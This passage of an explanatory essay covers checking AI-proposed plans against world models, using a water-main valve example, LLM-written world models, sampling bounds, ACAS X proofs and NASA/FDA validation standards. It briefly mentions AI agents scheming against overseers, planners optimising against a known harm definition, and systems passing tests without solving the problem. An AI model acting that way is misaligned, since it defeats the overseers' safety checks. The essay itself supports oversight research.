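Level 0 has no world model because nobody has written the assumptions down, and level 5 has none because the claim doesn't depend on any assumptions. But a level 5 claim can only be about the system's outputs, so it can't cover physical things such as pipes.

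Suppose a coarse model tracks only which 1-bar band the water's pressure is in. The model is a "sound abstraction" if it allows every move between bands that physics allows. (The formal definition also handles probabilities.) This is the same idea as the overapproximations in Ammann's virus example, but measured against the laws of physics. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation needed to build and verify such a model. The suggested remedy is to build models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

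The valve leaf suits level 3, perhaps with a piece of level 4 inside it. The physics of the water is simple enough to derive. If a valve shuts faster than a pressure wave can travel to the end of the pipe and back, the pressure rises by the density of water times the speed of the wave times the drop in flow speed. If the wave moves at 1,000 metres per second and the water slows by 1 metre per second, the pressure rises by 10 bar. But the thickness of the pipe wall has to come from samples and an expert's judgment.

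Level 4 isn't possible for the fish, because nobody can work out a chemical's effect on trout from the laws of physics, so the choice is between levels 2 and 3. If toxicologists have already published dose-response curves for the chemical, they can audit a handful of models and reach level 3. For a new compound, there may be dozens of plausible mechanisms, and a machine-generated collection of models might cover more of them than any panel of experts would. The experts could then check whether the collection gives reasonable weight to the mechanisms they know about.

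The residents don't fit well anywhere on the scale. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, which keeps the model readable but replaces the leaf's question, "will people boil their water?", with "is the plan safe even if they don't?" If the answer is no, the company has to change the plan.

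The checks on a single plan can reasonably use models at different levels, with strong models of the machinery and weaker ones of people. But the overseer should know which level each verdict came from, because "below 1 in 1,000" deserves much less trust when it comes from a black box than from an audited model.

### Having a language model write the program

Engineers can justify writing the pressure model by hand because they will use it for years. A plan with thousands of leaves may need far more models than anyone has time to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as probabilistic programs, and expect the programs to reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

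Most of the research so far uses games. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, 2026) lists what a generated program must contain: the rules, the legal actions, how each action changes the state, what each player can see, and the rewards. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a typical procedure. A language model receives the rules in plain English and records of some randomly played games. It then writes a Python program with separate functions that return the starting state, list the legal actions, compute the next state, detect the end of the game, and give the score. A checker replays the recorded games through the program and sends any discrepancy back to the language model, which corrects the code. Once the program matches the records, an ordinary search algorithm uses it to plan.

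The same structure would work for the water company. The state might be "valve 40% open, pressure 6.2 bar, tankers not yet arrived". The central function would take that state and the step "close by another 10%", and return the new state.

If several parties act and none of them sees everything, the natural model is a partially observable stochastic game. It consists of the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given everyone's actions, and what each player observes. In a game about the boil-water notice, the players would be the company and the households. The households see the letter but not the laboratory results, and the company can't see whether households boil their water.

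*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes generated models ranging from simple state machines to full simulators. In all of them, the world model is a separate object that people can inspect, replay and check, instead of staying inside the neural network. But each environment needs its own program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) tries the approach on puzzles that come without instructions. As the agent explores, it writes Python code that records its current hypothesis about how the puzzle works. In general, a language model makes proposals and something outside it checks them, so the approach works only as well as the check.

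### Models that run but don't match

The most direct evidence on this comes from *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, a November 2026 study by Djaffal and colleagues. Some of its results on games came up earlier. The researchers wrote 44 scenarios: 10 toy problems for testing their own scoring program, 9 games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations such as dividing scarce resources, and 14 cultural scenarios in which the right action depends on local norms. Five language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash) turned the descriptions into stochastic games. The analysis covers 410 first attempts, of which 135 were for the games, 135 for the open-ended situations and 140 for the cultural scenarios.

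Each game had a reference version written by the researchers. To compare a generated model with it, they used two measures. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

For example, if the reference has 10 transitions and the generated model has 40, of which 8 match, coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.32. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of coverage and precision, so including every conceivable transition doesn't produce a high score. The scoring program first pairs up players, states and actions that the two models name differently, and it follows each game for three moves.

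Of the 135 outputs, 134 passed a mechanical audit for faults such as probabilities that don't sum to one. The 28 exact matches on the games account for much of the mean F1 of 0.366, since the other 106 models that passed the audit averaged only about 0.20. All 135 outputs passed an automated checklist of what each model should contain, so the checklist couldn't distinguish better models from worse ones.

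The language models mostly erred by adding things. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case. All 27 of its outputs were valid, but only one was an exact match, and its mean F1 of 0.171 was the lowest of the five. One of its outputs contained the extra bidding mentioned earlier, expanding a compact game to 101 states even though the description ruled out new bids. Llama 3.3, a much older model, had the most exact matches, nine. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning for these requests, so the scores may understate what the newer ones can do.

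Adding structure to a model can cause harm. If a model of the boil-water notice includes a second reminder that the company never planned to send, a verifier could approve the plan because of that reminder. The added structure also makes the model harder to audit, since someone has to read 101 states instead of a few.

The pattern was roughly the opposite on the open-ended situations. Four of the five models left out much of the expected structure, with coverage between 0.21 and 0.38, but most of what they included was justified. Only 104 of 135 outputs passed the mechanical audit. Omissions are probably the bigger worry for water-company plans, because those plans are more like these situations than like games.

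Djaffal and colleagues gave each cultural scenario with and without the name of the country. Naming the country changed the automated scores for meaning by at most 0.019, but it lowered F1 by 0.144 for Qwen, 0.061 for GPT-5.6 and 0.021 for Claude, and raised it by 0.010 for Llama. The study also reports a small fall for DeepSeek, but it estimates DeepSeek's score without the country from the other four. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the label was India, Llama's model allowed the robot to go from evidence to punishment in two steps. When the label was a Native American setting in the United States, the model was a chain of 16 states. None of the language models wrote down a stereotype, so a search for offensive words would not have detected a problem.

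This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish bias. Each combination had only one sample, and the same model can give different answers to identical requests. On the games, only 4 of the 45 model-game pairings matched the reference in all three attempts. The researchers also plan to have people judge, without seeing the country labels, whether the differences are justified, but they haven't done this yet.

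A mismatch with the reference needn't be an error either. One engineer might describe the valve as open or closed, and another might use ten positions. Both descriptions could be right, but they would score badly against each other. The same thing happened in the toy problems, where a hand-written model that should have scored close to 1 got 0.68 because it split events more finely than the reference did. Agreement on the games also depended more on the game than on the language model, with mean F1 ranging from 0.095 to 0.634. If five models all differ from the reference on the same game, the description most likely allows several reasonable versions.

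So the 28 exact matches are a lower bound on how many of the models were good enough. The true number is unknown because the study didn't test whether the mismatches would change a planner's decisions, which is what an overseer needs to know. In the valve example, two versions of the model are equally good if they produce the same answer to the query.

### When the rules are complete

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Language models wrote programs to simulate three small worlds with known rules, one of them a triage queue whose patients can deteriorate. The programs reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each next state itself got none of them right. Small errors add up in step-by-step prediction. A predictor with a 1% chance of error at each step has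 only about an 82% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. A correct program doesn't have this problem. The programs also gave correct answers for inputs ten times larger than usual, where a neural network trained on 10,000 examples got every answer wrong.

"Verified" in the title means only that a program has the right form and runs without breaking conditions its author has declared, such as that a queue never has a negative length. A second language model may also criticise the program. None of this shows that the rules are right. When a weak language model wrote the programs, the check accepted all of them, though none was correct in all cases. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the gap between model and reality, so any remaining error is in the declared rules or in how observations are turned into symbols. That is close to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint,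 though people can at least read a list of declared rules.

They can't count on the language model to notice that a rule is missing. Aguilar Martín tested this with a board game that has a special tiebreak, which decides about half of all games between competent players but only 2.5% of games played at random. A program without the rule scored 100% on a test made of random games, but won only 40% of its games against an opponent that knew the rule, compared with about 50% in an even match. The language models translated the rules they were given but didn't infer the missing one, even from additional examples chosen to show it at work.

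The expected harm from a missing rule follows a simple formula:

danger = cost × (1 − r)^N,

where cost is how much the missing rule hurts, r is the probability that one random game triggers it, and N is the number of random games in the test. If one random sequence of valve movements in 1,000 would set off a dangerous surge, a test with 1,000 random sequences has a 37% chance of missing it. A few well-chosen tests can do much better. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built by hand, 2,000 random runs missed a fault that came to light when a single run by a competent planner replaced one of them.

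These results are more consistent with those of Djaffal and colleagues than they first appear. Language models write accurate programs for small worlds when given all the rules, but do much worse when they have to decide what belongs in the model. Even with complete rules, success may depend on the kind of world. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for 3D worlds written as code, finds that far more programs run than produce worlds that make physical sense. This suggests that the water company could let an AI system write the pressure model from a hydraulics textbook and the network's records, but should be much warier of a river model written from a paragraph about the river.

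### The outcome, the threshold and the omissions

Nobody can compute which outcome the query should be about. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful event a normative decision that people should make, and say a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A leaf needs a less ambitious definition. The definition of a burst, for example, only has to work for this pipe this week, and engineers who get it slightly wrong can correct it for the next plan. Writing the definition becomes harder if the planner knows it and searches for plans that satisfy it.

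Setting the threshold means choosing how much risk to accept and how to divide it among the steps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for AI agents at a company it calls RobotCorp. The safety case limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000, split equally into 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against its overseers. The equal split keeps the arithmetic simple, but nothing suggests that the two dangers are equally likely or equally hard to reduce. The allocations at the next level down have not yet been filled in.

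A water company that accepts a total risk of 1 in 1,000 from 400 valve movements could allow each movement a risk of 1 in 400,000. Allowing more risk for the few difficult closures and almost none for the routine ones would make more sense. The company can't just check each movement against the 1 in 1,000 limit, because 400 acceptable steps could easily add up to an unacceptable plan.

The model can also leave out things that matter. Experts have to audit a model before it reaches level 3, and ARIA's programme also expects people to do this kind of work. They can get some help by asking several language models to write the model independently and comparing the results. If two of five versions include the water's temperature, someone should decide whether temperature matters. But the comparison can't reveal what all five omit. A biologist who knows that stretch of river will probably find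 those gaps faster than another language model would, at least as long as facts like where the trout spawn aren't written down.

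## Running the model or proving a bound inside it

Once the water company has settled its query about the main valve and built a pressure model, it can get a verdict in two ways. It can run the model many times, varying whatever the engineers don't know, and count how often the pipe bursts. Or it can prove that the pipe doesn't burst in any case the model allows. Both verdicts apply only to the model, but the two methods require different things from the engineers and rule out different things.

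### Counting bursts in simulated runs

The engineers don't know exactly how fast the water will be moving on Tuesday, how stiff the old iron is, or how quickly the crew will turn the wheel. For each run, a program draws a value for each of these from a probability distribution that the engineers have chosen, and then simulates the closure. Suppose they do this 3,000 times and the pipe never bursts. If the chance of a burst in the model is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

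p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 runs finish without a burst, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a burst is about 1 in 1,000 per run. If the chance were higher, 3,000 runs without a burst would happen less than one time in twenty. A single burst among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

Showing that a risk is smaller takes more runs. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean runs. If the company divides a total risk of 1 in 1,000 equally among 400 valve movements, each movement needs 1.2 million clean runs. At one second per simulated movement, the whole set would take 15 years on one processor. Simulating all 400 movements in every run takes much less computing time, because 3,000 clean runs of the whole plan bound the total risk directly. Those runs would take the same processor about two weeks, but they require a model that covers all the movements together.

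The same arithmetic applies to physical trials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The trial supports that conclusion with only about 63% confidence, and the formula's 95% bound is three failures per million miles. They add that the conclusion could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. A simulation has the same limitation, because its runs cover only the conditions somebody thought to include.

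### A proof about the valve

For the proof, the engineers can start from the earlier formula for the surge after a sudden closure. In symbols, with ρ for the density, c for the wave speed and Δv for the change in flow speed, it is

Δp = ρ × c × Δv.

The density is 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. The wave speed depends on the stiffness of the pipe, which nobody knows exactly, but the engineers are confident that it lies between 1,000 and 1,300 metres per second. At 2 a.m. the water moves at 0.5 metres per second or less. Raising any of these numbers raises the surge, so the worst case has all of them at their highest:

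1,000 × 1,300 × 0.5 = 650,000 pascals, or 6.5 bar.

Adding the 5 bar of static pressure already in the main gives 11.5 bar, below the pipe's rating of 16 bar. Closing the valve more slowly can't increase the surge in a simple pipe, so the result also holds for every closing time, and the chance of exceeding the rating is zero within the model. One multiplication covers infinitely many combinations, including the worst one, which random runs would almost never hit exactly.

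The proof assumes several things about the real main:

- The flow is at most 0.5 metres per second when the closure starts, and nobody closes another valve before the surge has died away.
- The static pressure is at most 5 bar even at the lowest point of the main, and no pump raises it when the flow stops.
- The main behaves like one uniform pipe full of water. (Branches and trapped air can cause surges that the formula misses.)
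- The worn pipe is still as strong as its rating.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. If rust has reduced the pipe's strength to 12 bar, the margin falls from 4.5 bar to 0.5. If the strength is down to 11 bar, the pipe may burst even though the algebra is correct. Still, the engineers' task is easier than forecasting a burst. They now have a short list of statements, and they can check most of them with a flow meter, a pressure gauge and a map of the network, though the strength of the iron remains hard to judge. A monitor could stop the crew if the flow went above 0.5.

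With 11 bar to spare above the static pressure, the proof also works for any change in flow of up to 0.84 metres per second, so the engineers can check each of the 400 movements with a single comparison, provided the assumptions hold at that valve. Control engineers call a set of permitted actions like this a control envelope. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses envelopes to verify neural networks that control machines. In its running example, one car follows another. The envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only when the distance and speed leave enough room. Once someone has proved that every permitted action is safe, a separate tool only has to check that the network never chooses a forbidden one, so nobody needs to understand how the network chooses.

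A big advantage of sampling is that it needs only a program that runs, while a proof needs equations that a person or an AI system can reason about. The engineers may have to settle for sampling when they have a citywide network with dozens of pumps and a simulator that nobody fully understands.

### Ranges instead of probabilities

To sample wave speeds, the engineers had to choose a probability distribution. The proof treated the wave speed as nondeterministic, meaning it could take any value from 1,000 to 1,300. Stating a range assumes less than choosing a bell curve centred on 1,150, which may be wrong for old iron. But a proof can fail because of a case that would hardly ever happen.

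A model can also combine probabilities with a range of values whose likelihoods are unknown. Suppose a nearby pump trips in 1 of every 2,000 valve closures and adds 5 bar to the surge. With a tripped pump, the peak pressure is 15 bar at a wave speed of 1,000 m/s, which is within the pipe's rating, and 16.5 bar at 1,300 m/s, which exceeds it. The chance of exceeding the rating is therefore zero at the low end of the range and 1 in 2,000 at the high end. Since the model doesn't specify how likely each wave speed is, the verifier has to report the worst case, 1 in 2,000.

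### Coarse models

Proofs about detailed models can take far too much computation, so verifiers often work with a coarser model instead. A proof about the coarse model carries over to the detailed one if the coarse model is a sound abstraction. Let f be one step of the detailed model, g one step of the coarse model, and a the rule that translates detailed states into coarse ones. The condition that Dalrymple and colleagues give is

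f followed by a ≼ a followed by g.

One can take a detailed step and then translate the result, or translate first and then take a coarse step. Any outcome of the first route must also be a possible outcome of the second.

Meeting this condition is easy, but getting a useful answer as well can take a lot of work. In the earlier coarse model with 1-bar bands, suppose the pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar in each step of a tenth of a second. The pressure can go from 6.9 to 7.1 in one step, so the model has to allow a move from the 6–7 band to the 7–8 band. It can also go from 7.9 to 8.1, so the model has to allow a move to the 8–9 band in the next step. After ten steps the model allows pressures above 16 bar, although the real pressure can't have risen by more than 2. The abstraction is sound, but the proof fails and the company has to reject a safe closure.

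Bands of 0.1 bar solve this problem. Each step then raises the pressure by at most two bands, so a pressure that starts below 7 bar stays below 9. But this takes ten times as many bands, and a model that tracks five quantities this finely has 100,000 times as many states. Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that overapproximations can be both sound and informative is therefore partly a doubt about how much computation they require, which varies greatly from one system to another.

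Proving that an abstraction is sound also requires a mathematical description of the detailed system, which is missing when a neural network learns the coarse model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier would therefore prove the route safe within that model. Delgrange proposes, as a research agenda, that the verifier track how reliable the model is in each part of the environment and mark such routes as uncertified. Current estimates of the model's error are conservative and often assume that conditions stay fixed, as Delgrange notes.

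### Levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, as they do world models and specifications.

| Level | Method | Result if no failure turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative check | None |
| 1–3 | Improvised tests, then a standard set of tests, then test templates that a program fills in at random | The cases tried went well |
| 4–5 | Fuzzing, in which a tool changes its tests in response to the results; at level 5 it also uses the system's internal states | An active search found nothing |
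| 6–7 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever; at level 7 it tries the most worrying inputs first | An estimate that is correct in the limit |
| 8 | As level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time | An estimate with a known margin |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A guarantee relative to the model |
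| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same guarantee, open to human inspection |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. The 3,000 random runs are closest to level 8, since the formula gives a bound after a finite number of runs, though the bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. The valve calculation reaches level 10. For longer proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough, because people only need to understand the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long.

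A higher level isn't always better at finding faults. Fuzzing may find a dangerous valve sequence much sooner than random sampling. But because fuzzing doesn't draw its tests at random, the 3/n formula can't convert a clean result into a probability. The company would do well to use fuzzing to look for failures and then random runs to get a bound. At any level, the model must also describe the right pipe, since one careful test on that pipe is worth more than a level 10 proof about a different one.

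### ACAS X

Researchers have applied this approach to ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent collisions between aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an instruction such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It uses a very large table of scores to choose the instruction. The designers computed the table from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, with a large penalty for near-collisions (aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other) and a small one for disturbing the pilot.

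The table was too large to verify directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore built a separate model of the two aircraft and worked out where each instruction would be safe. They made these assumptions about the flight:

- The pilot starts to obey within 5 seconds, or within 3 if the instruction strengthens an earlier one.
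- Before that, the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to a third of the acceleration of gravity.
- The pilot then accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more (a third for strengthened instructions) until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed, and keeps following the instruction until a new one arrives.
- Neither aircraft turns, the intruder's velocity stays constant, and the system knows exactly where both aircraft are.

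The pilot model is nondeterministic, since it allows any acceleration above the minimum. A single curve bounds all these possible flights from below. A pilot who does the bare minimum after an instruction to climb follows a parabola and then a straight line, and every other pilot who complies flies on or above that path. An intruder that stays far enough below the path, or to the side of it, is therefore safe from all of them. The researchers proved this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The proof gave them formulas for the safe regions, so they could check any entry in the table with simple arithmetic.

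The check covered all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Assuming a 3-second delay, either the table's instruction was provably safe or no instruction was at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, more than 15 billion points, the table's instruction failed the safety condition although another would have passed.

In one of these cases, the intruder is 1,200 feet above and 4,000 feet away. The pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while the intruder descends at the same rate. If both kept going, they would cross altitudes before they met and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's instruction is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys it immediately levels off into the intruder's path, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically. The researchers traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the designers then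 began improving.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less alarming than this. ACAS X can issue a new instruction every second, and often delays disruptive ones by design, but in the 2015 model the first instruction stood forever. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allowed for a later correction. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how sharply they assumed pilots would react. In one remaining case, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher, and the instruction is to keep descending. Even the steepest descent the system can order won't get the aircraft clear in time, but an immediate order to climb would have.

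The proof covers the safe regions, but the comparison with the table is weaker because the researchers checked only the table's points, and ACAS X interpolates between them. They therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification. The designers' simulations had independently found a fault like the "do not climb" case, so the main benefit of the proof may have been its coverage. It gave the designers a complete list of suspect points to test further. The safe regions don't depend on any one version of the table, so the researchers can reuse them when it changes.

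The assumptions about pilots came from people, and real pilots don't always fit them. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an older system, TCAS, and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A proof that assumes the pilot obeys the system doesn't cover a pilot who follows the controller instead. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops a different assumption, that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible move, and proves that under certain conditions the pilot can always escape. The proof still has to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

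Engineers have also proposed replacing the table with compact neural networks, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes. Teuber and colleagues tested their envelope method on such networks. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time, and for others they listed every region where the network's choices leave the envelope. Because this check covers continuous regions instead of separate points, it avoids the gap left by the earlier comparison.

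### Whether physics can supply the model

Level 4 on the scale of world models requires deriving the model from the basic laws of physics, which would leave people much less to judge. Dickson doubts that this is possible, arguing that physics, like biology, has nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that physics does have one, citing the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, accounts for everything in ordinary human experience. The combined theory may fail near black holes or at particle energies above about 10^11 electron volts, but a chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts.

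Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, offered to bet against this. Almost nobody can compute what the Standard Model predicts about everyday materials, so a conflict between its predictions and how those materials behave could easily go unnoticed. In Habryka's view, engineers use separate approximations for each application, fill the gaps with measurements, and overbuild to suppress effects they can't model. Habryka's test case was water. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under pressure, and would not predict exotic forms of ice such as Ice VII.

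Steven Byrnes, a researcher who has worked on molecular simulations, agreed with Omohundro on the narrower claim that an imaginary computer of unlimited power, running the Standard Model with no adjustable parameters, would correctly predict the freezing point of water. He argued that gravity between molecules and the weak nuclear force are irrelevant to freezing, and that the strong force matters only because it makes atomic nuclei. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light. The theory of these has passed extremely precise tests, including two very different measurements of one constant that agree to about one part in 100 million. Any new effect large enough to change how water freezes would almost certainly have shown up in such experiments.

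Byrnes seems to be right about this, but also said that Habryka was probably right about formal verification. The two claims are compatible because an overseer can't use a derivation that exists only in principle. A level 4 model requires an actual chain of proofs from the basic laws to the material in question, and nobody has produced one for freezing water.

The valve proof needs much less. Its formula follows from the conservation of mass and momentum, and it uses a measured range for the stiffness of the iron. Omohundro similarly noted that one can often prove limits on a system's behaviour without simulating it. For example, the total energy of an ideal spring stays constant, which limits how far it can stretch. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that the specification forbid actions that take a system outside the conditions where the physical theory is known to be accurate.

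### ARIA's programme since 2024

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme began with an ambitious version of this approach. In its 2024 thesis, Dalrymple described a "gatekeeper" with three AI components. One would help experts build a mathematical model of the task and its safety criteria, another would search for proofs, and a third would train a controller that was easy to verify. Dalrymple aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9. Every certificate would depend on the world models, so these "must be audited by teams of humans", and the modelling language had to be readable by people.

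Dalrymple also wanted to start with applications that scientists already understood in principle, and where small differences in starting conditions didn't make the outcome unpredictable. They should be difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. A water network fits quite well. A river with a new chemical in it may not, because scientists don't yet know how the chemical affects the fish.

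On 28 November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA announced it was cancelling the next phase of the machine-learning work. General-purpose AI was improving so fast that Dalrymple thought the programme would probably select no applicant. The agency moved the phase's £18 million to the modelling and proof tools. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Dalrymple also expected proofs to be useful for training AI systems, since a system can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but a proof has to cover every case.

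By May 2026, Ammann was directing the programme and had written a new thesis, which describes many AI agents producing proofs far larger than any human team could. Some of these proofs would use neural certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. With such proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme is also funding tools that show human auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

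The expected bottleneck changed between the two theses. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that AI systems could find the proofs at all, but a machine-checked proof of 17 million lines has since made this a much smaller worry. Human auditors are still needed, and this need is probably easiest to meet in cybersecurity, where the programme is starting. Auditors of a firewall can read its code and the rules it has to follow, while auditing the valve proof requires someone to dig down to the main and measure it. An earlier American project also showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even aboard a piloted helicopter.

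## Testing a model against reality

The surge formula behind the valve proof has a long record, but the company's simulator could still be wrong about this main because of errors in its code or in the numbers entered into it. Engineers who build spacecraft and medical implants have the same problem, because they often have to make decisions before they can test the real thing. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, sets 43 requirements for dealing with this problem. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has an equivalent for medical devices, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in its guidance for companies that submit simulations as evidence, *Assessing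 the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

### From the code to the whole main

Verification comes first and needs no real-world measurements. The engineers verify the code by giving the program a problem whose exact answer they know. A sudden closure in a uniform, frictionless pipe is a good choice, because the formula gives a surge of 6.5 bar for the worst case in the valve proof. If the program's answer never gets close to 6.5 bar, however finely it calculates, the code has a bug.

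The engineers also have to estimate the numerical error. The program divides the pipe into segments and time into steps, and it loses accuracy when these are coarse. Suppose the surge comes out at 6.1 bar with 100-metre segments, 6.3 with 50-metre segments and 6.4 with 25-metre segments. The change halves each time, so the results approach about 6.5 bar, and the error with 25-metre segments is about 0.1 bar. This method doesn't require a known answer, so it also works for the real network. NASA's standard also covers mistakes in typing the inputs. For example, the program can copy its inputs to a file so that someone can check them against the intended values.

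Validation starts with checking that the model contains the right things for the question. Under NASA's standard, no comparison with data counts until people have established this. Engineers then compare the model with measurements, usually testing the parts before the whole because errors in a whole system can cancel. Suppose the simulator's wave speed is 20% too low and the company's flow meter reads 25% too high. The surge depends on the product of the two, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the simulator predicts every surge correctly. When the company replaces the faulty meter, the simulator underestimates every surge by 20%. A separate test of the wave speed would have revealed the error.

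Sometimes developers can only test a model against a substitute for the real system. In a webinar on the FDA's guidance, agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan (2024) discussed metal implants that heat up during an MRI scan. Developers can hardly validate a model of that heating with data from patients, so they use a laboratory experiment and then have to judge how closely the experimental setup resembles a patient. ASME (2026) lists a separate standard on a similar problem in nuclear power, where test facilities differ from the real plant.

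The FDA distinguishes validation from calibration, in which people adjust a model until it fits some data. If the engineers tune the simulator's friction until it reproduces January's closure, the match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. February's closure is a real test if nobody used its readings to build the simulator.

The comparison also has to allow for uncertainty in both the prediction and the measurement. At a minimum, NASA requires their uncertainty intervals to overlap. This requirement is weak on its own, because a model with wider uncertainty passes more easily. A prediction of 9 bar, give or take 5, overlaps with almost any reading from the main but is useless for deciding whether a pipe that fails at 12 bar will hold. The engineers therefore also need a limit on the size of the error, derived from the decision they have to make.

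NASA grades the result from 0 to 4:

| Level | What people have compared with the model | Example for the pressure model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its real setting, over its full range of operation, for every output | Loggers on this main, at every flow and closing speed the company will use |
| 3 | The real system in a representative setting, over much of its range, for all important outputs | Several closures on this main at typical flows |
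| 2 | A similar system, for some important outputs | Closures on another company's main of the same age |
| 1 | No measurements, but the concept suits the question | A hydraulics expert's review |
| 0 | Too little to judge | A program someone found on an old laptop |

At levels 2 to 4, a more accurate model that has itself reached that level can replace the measurements. The tested range is the region that encloses all successful comparisons, which NASA calls the domain of validation. Each output can have its own domain, so the simulator might predict peak pressure reliably but not how much rust the surge shakes loose. Conditions between the tested points count as inside the region, which is reasonable if the pipe's behaviour changes smoothly. But a main that resonates at one particular closing time could fail between two successful tests.

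### More evidence where a mistake costs more

Level 4 evidence on every leaf would be too expensive, so the standards tie the amount of evidence to the risk of relying on the model. That risk depends on the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. NASA grades each from 1 to 5 and combines the grades in a grid. If the simulator is the only evidence and a mistake could cause severe injuries, the project is a clear candidate for meeting every requirement in the standard. There is no strong reason to require this if the simulator only supplements plentiful measurements of the real system.

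V&V 40 works similarly but in more detail. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* explains that a user grades the work on 23 factors, such as software quality, and chooses the target grade for each based on the risk.

This is sensible, but it causes a problem for novel actions. When nobody has tried an action, there are no measurements of it to use alongside the model, so the model's influence is high and the standards require the most evidence where the least exists. NASA's separate grade for how well a model suits a proposed use reflects this. A model that nobody has used before, or has used only for very different purposes, gets the lowest grade above "insufficient evidence". The overseer at least learns from the grade that the verdict is weak, which they would not learn from "the simulator predicts no burst" alone.

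People make the final decision under all of these documents. The FDA's nine-step procedure begins with a specific question about the real world, such as whether a device resists fracture under the worst expected load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Developers argue that their planned evidence will be enough, collect it, and then argue again from the results. Pathmanathan describes this last assessment as a matter of engineering and clinical judgment. The guidance doesn't specify how much credibility any type of submission needs. NASA advises against combining its grades, so a good score for software can't hide a bad one for validation.

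### A plate for broken ribs

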